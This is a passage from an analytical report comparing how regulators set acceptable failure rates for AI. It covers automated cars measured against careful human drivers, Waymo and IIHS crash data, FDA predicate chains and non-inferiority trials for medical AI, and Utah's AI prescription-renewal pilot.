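The table applies each of these designs to the metro to make them easier to compare. The aviation row assumes 365,000 train-hours a year, 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and 20 deaths per accident. The last column shows what would happen if the old line had been four times safer.

| Design | Limit | Deaths allowed per year | If the old line had killed 0.5 a year |
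|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, as in GAMAB | The old line's rate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Improvement, as in automatic landing | A tenth of the old line's rate | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Share of the lowest death rate, as in MEM | 10^-5 per regular passenger | 2 | 2 |
| Small fraction of everyday risk, as in the nuclear goals | 5 × 10^-7 per regular passenger | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed number, as in aviation | 10^-9 per hour for each condition | 0.7, from technical failures only | 0.7 |

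The nuclear approach gives the lowest limit for the original line, but it would be a poor choice here. A replacement metro that cut deaths from 2 to 0.2 a year would exceed the limit, so the old line would stay in service with ten times as many deaths. Limiting a reactor to a small fraction of background risk makes sense because building it doesn't change its neighbours' other risks. People who cite the nuclear goals to justify strict limits on AI should therefore say whether the AI adds a risk or replaces one. For an AI system that takes over an existing task, GAMAB and automatic landing are better precedents, and they support limits anywhere from parity with the existing system to a tenfold improvement.

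MEM and the aviation limit both divide a total allowed risk by a guessed number of sources, 20 systems for MEM and 100 failure conditions for aviation. That number would be much harder to guess for AI, because one person might depend on AI systems at work, on the road, in hospital and at the bank without knowing how many there were. If 200 of them each posed the maximum risk MEM allows, 10^-5 a year, their combined risk would be 2 × 10^-3 a year, as high as the cancer risk in the NRC's baseline. A regulator who sets a separate limit for each product needs some way to track the combined risk.

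## Automated driving and the human driver as the standard

Governments have counted road crashes for decades, so regulators can compare automated cars with human drivers far more directly than aviation authorities can make such a comparison for air taxis. Lawmakers in several places have made the human driver their standard, and most of them chose a careful driver, although the best crash data compare automated cars with the average driver.

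### The legal tests

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", that is, a positive balance of risks. This standard is slightly stricter than parity with human drivers, and it concerns total harm.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests an indicative limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for European cars, lorries and buses. At 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate of roughly one per 100 million miles. At 60 miles per hour, it is one per 600 million miles, so an hourly limit is stricter per mile on faster roads.

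Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A fleet that drove well but added so much traffic that crashes rose would not meet the second aim. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as an existing legal benchmark for human drivers. Anyone who drives below that standard can be convicted of careless driving.

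The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes draft principles under which automated vehicles must at least match careful and competent drivers. It rejects a numerical target. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant crash rates, local police records are unreliable in places, and crash totals arrive too late for a decision made before launch. Officials would instead judge how a vehicle behaves, including how well it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather.

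The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. Driving examiners make a similar assumption about people, with some justification, because someone who brakes properly for one cyclist will usually brake for the next. Software, however, can pass every test and still fail in a rare situation that nobody tested. The yearly monitoring that the Act requires will therefore have to check whether the vehicles are as safe as careful drivers in practice.

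The United Nations (UN) has adopted similar wording. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the rules on 24 June 2026. The draft of the new regulation, No. 185, called for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a companion set of technical rules has no single pass mark. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

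The United States has no comparable national test. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and companies that run automated cars must report certain crashes to the federal government. As of July 2026, they didn't have to report how many miles the cars had driven.

| Rule | Reference driver | Limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | Human drivers in general | Less harm overall | Advice, published in 2017 |
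| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Existing traffic and carefully driven vehicles | Indicative 10^-7 deaths per hour | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers | At least as safe, and safer roads overall | Passed, but the principles go to Parliament in 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A competent and careful driver | At least as safe | Adopted, and expected in force in early 2027 |
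| US federal rules | None | None, only crash reports | In force |

### Average, sober and careful drivers

Britain's Law Commissions offered three possible standards in their review of automated driving: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

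The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such drivers account for a share c of crashes and a share m of miles, the rate for everyone else is

average rate × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − m)

Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. Nobody knows what share of miles people drive drunk, but if it is 2%, the death rate per mile for sober drivers is 71% of the average (0.7 ÷ 0.98). If it is 10%, the sober rate is 78% of the average. In both cases, a car 10% safer than the average driver, which RAND's early-release policy would have allowed, would kill more people per mile than sober drivers do.

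A careful driver also avoids speeding and distraction. Suppose all careless driving accounts for 60% of deaths and 20% of miles. Careful drivers then have half the average death rate, so requiring a car to match them is the same as setting k = 0.5 against all drivers. A car with 0.6 times the average death rate would pass the German test but fail the British one.

The draft British principles say that any comparison should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in similar places. That will be hard with crash statistics, because police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records the miles that drunk drivers complete safely. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition of the careful and competent driver based on skill: someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

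Insurers have measured one stricter baseline, drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo's driverless taxis, which had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. This implies that drivers of recent models have a claim rate about a fifth below the average, but using them as the baseline barely changed the result. The choice of baseline can decide whether a car meets the standard if it is only somewhat better than the average driver, but it matters much less if the car is ten times better.

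### How a model driver judges a crash

For a single crash, a regulator can simulate what a careful driver would have done. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, includes a model for cases where another car cuts in:

1. Once the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger.
2. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
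3. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is a hard stop on a dry road.
4. If the model driver avoids the collision, the automated car must avoid it too.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40 km/h. The gap between them shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by another 0.7 metres before the speeds match, for a total of 10 metres. A crash counts as avoidable, and the automated car fails the test, only if the gap was longer than that.

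If the model driver reacted half a second more slowly, it would need 2.8 metres more to avoid a crash, so a crash that began with a gap of 11 metres would change from avoidable to excusable. The model can also be too lenient for a machine. An automated car that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need only 4.7 metres, yet a crash that began with a gap of eight metres would still count as excusable. Under ALARP, that crash would not be excusable if the faster reaction were cheap to provide.

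Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. In 2022, it published simulations of a small set of real fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software therefore had two thirds as many collisions as the model driver, a much narrower advantage than Waymo's cars have over average drivers on real roads.

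Such models usually start when the danger appears, so they can leave out much of what careful drivers do beforehand. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. But a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 beside a school at drop-off time. Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed, and 17² − 6² is about 16². So with the same reactions, a car approaching at 16 miles per hour would have stopped just short of the child.

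### Waymo's crash record

The largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page that the company updates regularly. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's staff wrote it, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

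The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The rate ratio is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so it can be compared directly with a margin factor. The 95% intervals come from a standard calculation that uses the counts and treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
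| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |

These counts include crashes that were other people's fault. They also depend on how Waymo calculated the human figures. Police count crashes, but the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo uses the vehicle rate. If it used the crash rate, a driverless car that was in crashes as often as the average human-driven car would look almost twice as dangerous.

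Location matters even more. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their overall rate is three. The human benchmark for a taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be five. If the fleet crashes four times per million miles, it looks a third worse than human drivers before the adjustment and a fifth better after it. Waymo weights its human benchmark this way, but it leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, so its results don't cover freeway driving.

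People also fail to report many crashes, while driverless taxi companies must report even minor crashes if someone is injured. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious-injury crashes or crashes where airbags deploy, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

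### Independent findings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has tried to account for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22% were serious enough to report, even counting doubtful cases.

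In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. The rate ratio was 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo drove very little there. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, so their study is an independent check on the crash counts and the benchmark but not on the distance driven.

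The two sources imply very different human baselines. The table compares their rates of injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Human rate, IIHS | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo's human rate without the reporting correction | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost the whole difference between Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS baseline. In San Francisco a large gap remains, probably because Waymo's benchmark reflects the dense streets where its taxis work, while the IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer for a taxi service, but against the lower IIHS baseline, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would fall from 90% to 47%. That comparison is harsh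 on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. Even so, Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either baseline.

Injuries fell partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside to be hurt. But Waymo's crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as its crashes with injuries, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

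The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which had doubted RAND's forecast in 2017, welcomed the IIHS results. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins complained that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The IIHS president was more guarded in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calling the cars safer "on a limited scale".

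### Fatal crashes and other companies

Nobody yet knows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance. At the same rate, human drivers would be in about six over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately, but it counts three that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Even if Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, they would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo considers its mileage too low to draw a conclusion about deaths.

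The large fall in serious injuries is encouraging evidence that automated driving also reduces deaths, since many of the same mistakes cause both. It is not proof, because the ratio of deaths to injuries could be different for automated drivers than for human ones.

The evidence for other companies is much weaker because they publish few or no mileage figures. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a human driver might have reported. Cruise had announced about five million driverless miles by then, which would make its rate about eight such crashes per million miles. That is three times the IIHS's human rate for the San Francisco area, where most of the crashes happened. But an adjustment for dense streets as large as Waymo's would make the two rates nearly equal.

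Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo in San Francisco, but it had data on less than a million Cruise miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator but compares only the types of crash, without accounting for mileage. Neither study can show whether any company other than Waymo meets a human standard, and a regulator shouldn't assume that other companies do because Waymo's cars do well.

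### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a good average safety record is not enough for automated cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work with the law professor William Widen, he has two main objections to judging the cars by total harm. A company could use its good record to excuse careless driving in a particular case, and it could reduce total deaths while moving risk onto pedestrians or other vulnerable people.

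Courts hold a driver who runs a red light liable for the resulting crash, even after 30 years of safe driving. Koopman and Widen want the same duty of care to apply to a computer driver, with the manufacturer responsible when the computer falls short. An average injury rate can miss such failures. In late 2025, for example, Austin's school district reported at least 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. No child was hurt, so these incidents did not raise the injury rate, but a careful driver would not have repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

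Defenders of the average can reply that any driver makes mistakes over a long enough distance. A typical American would need about 20,000 years to drive 271 million miles, and even a very careful driver would make a careless mistake in that time. If regulators banned a fleet for every such lapse, passengers would go back to human drivers, who injure more people. On this view, regulators should use the average to decide whether the cars may operate, and courts should deal with individual crashes.

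This reply is a convincing argument against a ban, but it doesn't excuse a company from fixing a known fault. Fining one driver for passing a stopped school bus doesn't change how anyone else drives, whereas Waymo can correct the same fault in every car, and it recalled its software in December 2025 to do so. Koopman's duty of care would give the company a financial reason to fix such faults before someone is hurt.

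Waymo's figures are reassuring about the transfer of risk to pedestrians and cyclists. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, and nine that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. The IIHS results are less clear for cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, a rate ratio of 1.19, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with anything from a large improvement to nearly four times the human rate.

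The figures resolve the objection only for Waymo's current cars. Another company's fleet, or a future version of Waymo's, could make its passengers safer and other people less safe, and still improve the average. Under the draft British principles, ministers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The principles don't define "disproportionate", so a small increase for cyclists might still be acceptable if everyone else became much safer. To enforce the principle, the government will need crash rates for each group, which will take longer to establish than the overall rate because each group has fewer crashes.

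## Medical AI compared with earlier devices and with doctors

Unlike rules for driverless cars, which compare a machine with a person, American rules for medical devices usually compare a new device with an earlier one, even when the new device will do part of a doctor's job. Medical AI therefore has two possible baselines, the earlier device and the doctor, which can lead to very different limits on failure rates.

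### Substantial equivalence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest must normally prove safety and effectiveness from scratch, a process called premarket approval. Most other devices that need a review take a cheaper route known as 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer picks a device already on the market, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) sets out the legal test:

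1. Both devices must have the same intended use.
2. If they also share the same technology, the new device passes.
3. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

This is a loose form of parity. The two devices can have different risks and benefits, so a riskier device can pass if the FDA thinks its extra benefit makes up for the risk. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, and manufacturers typically don't submit clinical data.

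A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can use a separate route called De Novo, and then serve as a predicate for others. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 94.6% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 went through 510(k) instead. The median review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo. More than a third of the predicates contained no AI.

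### How predicate chains drift

Each newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next, so small differences can add up until a device is very unlike the original. Critics call this predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes a chain that began in 1995 with a test for illicit drugs. In 2005 the maker of a program that helps diagnose autoimmune disease claimed it was equivalent to the drug test. In 2008 the maker of a test that identifies where a tumour started claimed it was equivalent to the autoimmune program. All three use software to compare a sample with a database, but the error rate that people tolerate in a drug test does not establish an acceptable rate for a cancer test.

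Some chains are much longer. According to *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, a typical mesh cleared between 2013 and 2015 had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. A manufacturer can also combine features from several predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a company that built a metal hip implant from parts of three accepted devices and sold it without a clinical trial. The implant shed metal particles, and the company had to recall it.

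*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of AI programs that read medical images, meaning the earlier devices to which their makers claimed equivalence. The predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, was OsteoDetect, which looks for broken wrists in X-rays. Transpara later served as the predicate for eight other breast-imaging products. The predicate for a program that spots collapsed lungs was another fracture detector.

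Transpara's predicate, the legal baseline for its clearance, was a wrist program, which would look absurd as the only standard. But the FDA also requires makers of this kind of software to show that doctors read better with it than without it, and that comparison mattered more. The clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a study in which 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of them showing cancer. With the software, their average score rose from 0.866 to 0.886. This score is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random cancer-free one.

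Shapiro (2014), a lawyer in private practice, defends the 510(k) route in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* as "controlled technological evolution". Shapiro compares it to common law, where each decision becomes a precedent for the next. Reviewers can concentrate on what has changed, and each accepted improvement gives competitors a new starting point. Under premarket approval, every manufacturer has to start again, and the FDA can't rely on a competitor's data without permission.

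This defence works well for a device whose parts engineers can test separately. If a company changes only the coating on a knee implant, nobody needs to retest the shape of the joint. The defence is less convincing for a neural network. Retraining can change the network's answer on any image, so the reviewer cannot set aside any part as unchanged.

### What recalls can show

If predicate chains led to unsafe products, recalls should be one sign of it. The FDA says in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices face a serious or moderately serious recall each year. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 12.6% of 510(k) devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. Premarket approval is for riskier products, such as many implants, so this difference doesn't show that the easier 510(k)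 route is safer.

The choice of predicate seems to affect a device's chance of being recalled. Devices whose predicates had the most serious type of recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves, according to *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023).

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices were recalled. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.8% of AI devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

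That threefold gap probably exaggerates the value of clinical studies. Products that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% for products without a clinical study and 3.7% for those with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

Recalls are also a poor substitute for an error rate. A program that misses 12% of cancers where its predecessor missed 10% might never be recalled, because no single doctor would see enough cases to notice. Researchers need to compare the two programs on similar patients to detect a difference of that size, and they rarely do. The title *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows the scale of the gap in testing.

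### Non-inferiority trials and their margins

In a non-inferiority trial, let d be the new method's error rate minus the old one's, and let δ be the margin by which the new method may be worse. The null hypothesis, which the researchers try to reject, is that the new method is unacceptably worse:

d ≥ δ

A non-inferiority trial tests the hypothesis that the new method is worse than the existing one by at least a set margin, δ. Researchers reject this hypothesis if the whole 95% confidence interval for d, the amount by which the new method is worse, lies below δ. An ordinary trial assumes no difference, so a small study can miss a real one and leave the impression that the methods are equal. In a non-inferiority trial, greater uncertainty widens the interval and makes it harder to show that the new method is acceptable.

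Suppose a standard reading of mammograms misses 10% of cancers and the margin is two percentage points. With 5,000 cancers in each group, the confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the measured difference in miss rates. The new method therefore passes only if it misses fewer than about 10.8% of cancers in the trial.

When researchers choose δ, they usually consider how much the old method achieves. If an old drug prevents ten deaths per 100 patients, a margin of ten would let a useless drug pass, so regulators often require the new drug to keep at least half the benefit, which gives a margin of five. Researchers also consider how much loss patients and doctors would accept in return for something else, such as a cheaper test or a shorter wait. The Copenhagen radiology staff who wanted AI to make fewer errors than people would presumably accept no loss.

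Cost, however, gives a company a reason to argue for a generous margin, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. The same margin can also be strict or lax depending on the baseline error rate. A margin of two percentage points gives a margin factor of k = 1.2 if the baseline is 10%, but k = 3 if it is 1%.

### Five small losses

Suppose the original product finds 90% of cancers, and a regulator lets each new product be up to two percentage points worse than the one before.

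| Product | Cancers found | Missed per 1,000 cancers | Within two points of its predecessor | Within two points of the original | Finds at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 100 | | | Yes |
| First successor | 88% | 120 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 86% | 140 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | 84% | 160 | Yes | No | No |
| Fourth | 82% | 180 | Yes | No | No |
| Fifth | 80% | 200 | Yes | No | No |

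After five products, the loss is ten points and the number of missed cancers has doubled, although every product met the rule. AI failure rates could rise in the same way if developers measure each model against a competitor's latest one.

Well-run trials would make a fall this steep unlikely, because a product that is truly two points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing. But with 5,000 cancers per group, a product that is one point worse passes more than a third of the time. A company that fails can also adjust the software and try again. Five successive products, each one point worse than the last, would lose five points in total. A 510(k) review that relies on laboratory tests may not detect losses of this size.

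The last two columns of the table show two safeguards. Comparing every product with the original stops the decline at the second successor, and an absolute floor of 85% stops it at the third. The first safeguard is unusually easy to apply to software that reads images, because a regulator can keep an archive of scans that developers never see and run each new product on it. Either safeguard can harm patients if it keeps a cheap, slightly worse product from those who would otherwise get no test.

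Regulators can also retire old baselines. The FDA has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976, most of them since 2012. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The EU's railway rule serves a similar purpose by requiring that a reference system still qualify for approval today.

### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard process or to one that used the AI software Transpara. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

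The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared the rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next is due. Their rate is a better measure than the number of cancers found, because it includes cancers that screening missed.

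| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of cancer-free women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the ratio of the rates of roughly 0.65 to 1.19. The rate with AI could therefore be about a third lower than with two radiologists or almost a fifth higher. AI-supported screening would pass a non-inferiority test that allowed a rate up to 20% higher, but not one that allowed only 15%.

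Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening and 44% less reading work for radiologists. The group had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers probably grow slowly enough that a later screening would have caught them, and a few might never have caused harm. The 27% reduction in interval cancers of the more aggressive types is more encouraging.

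A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports replacing the second reader with software but not replacing both. The workload saving also doesn't carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Even so, a trial this large is much better evidence about Transpara than the software's resemblance to a wrist-fracture program.

### A fixed threshold for an autonomous device

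In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. It had no predicate (a similar device already on the market to compare it with), so the FDA reviewed it through the De Novo pathway. The company tested it against absolute targets set in advance, which required it to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others.

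The trial analysed 819 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, using experts' diagnoses from more detailed images as the reference standard. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could have been below the 85% target.

The trial didn't measure how often eye doctors would have missed the disease in the same patients, so it can't show whether the program did as well as they would have. Whether that matters depends on what care the patient would otherwise have received. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and for them a program that misses 13% of cases is far better than no test. It could be worse for someone who would otherwise have seen a good specialist. A fixed threshold applies to both patients, and its main advantage is that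 it stays the same from one product to the next.

### Simulated cases and real patients

Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

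An earlier version had done even better against doctors. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that this version solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. The doctors solved 19.9%, but as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out, they could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, whereas the doctors in the 2026 study had reference materials.

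| Test | AI wrong | Doctors wrong | AI rate ÷ doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, no reference materials (2025) | 15% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Very hard cases, with reference materials (2026) | 17% | 64% | 0.27 |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 20% | 53% | 0.38 |

The AI system did better in every row, but its advantage shrank as the test became more like ordinary work. The doctors' error rate also depended heavily on which cases Microsoft chose and what help it allowed.

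None of these figures can serve as a background error rate for a hospital. Under parity with the last row, an AI system could misdiagnose 53% of emergency patients. A much-disputed 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that about 5.7% are actually misdiagnosed. Most emergency patients have common problems, and their doctors can examine them, ask a colleague or wait to see what happens.

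The ratio between the two error rates can also mislead. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients resemble Microsoft's emergency cases and doctors misdiagnose 2% of the rest. The doctors' overall error rate is then 4.6%. If the AI system also misdiagnoses 2% of the ordinary patients, its overall rate is 2.9%. If it misdiagnoses 4% of them, its overall rate is 4.8%, and the doctors are better overall. A hospital can't learn the AI system's error rate on ordinary patients from simulations made up of difficult cases.

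Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the cases came from the records of real patients in the hospital's emergency department. But the model worked from notes that doctors and nurses had already taken, so its accuracy is evidence of how well it can give a second opinion, not how well it could examine patients alone.

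### Prescription renewals without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company kept to a contract on safety and privacy. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

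The contract reduces physician review in stages, according to Healthesystems. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review each decision afterwards. After that, the company will check a random 10%, Fortune (2026) reports.

These stages depend on the number of patients rather than on an error rate, and they include too few patients to establish that the error rate is very low. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among the first 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%.

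Doctronic told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The figure seems to come from a company study of urgent-care consultations by video or phone, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes. The AI chose a treatment in line with the clinician's in 99% of those cases, but renewing a prescription is a different task from choosing a treatment in urgent care.

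The pilot's first results were less impressive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. At these rates, they would disagree with about 65 recommendations per 1,000 requests. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

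The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. The office that runs it replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. In Fortune, Whyte of the American Medical Association objected that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. A small error rate among doctors can do the same, and patients who can't get a renewal in time may miss doses. The pilot should be judged by whether the system makes more dangerous mistakes than the doctors who would otherwise handle the requests.

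Utah did make one comparison with existing practice. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's full medical record, and compared this requirement with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. An AI with the same information as a doctor won't necessarily match the doctor's error rate, because the doctor may notice a warning sign that the software misses.

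The 9% disagreement rate doesn't show whether the system performs as well as physicians either, since nobody has reported how often two physicians disagree about the same requests. The system would be close to their level if they disagree on 8% of requests, but far from it if they disagree on 1%. Utah could measure this cheaply during the first stage by sending each request to two physicians who can't see each other's answers, and asking a third to judge which disagreements would have put a patient at risk.

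## Whether equal error rates mean equal harm

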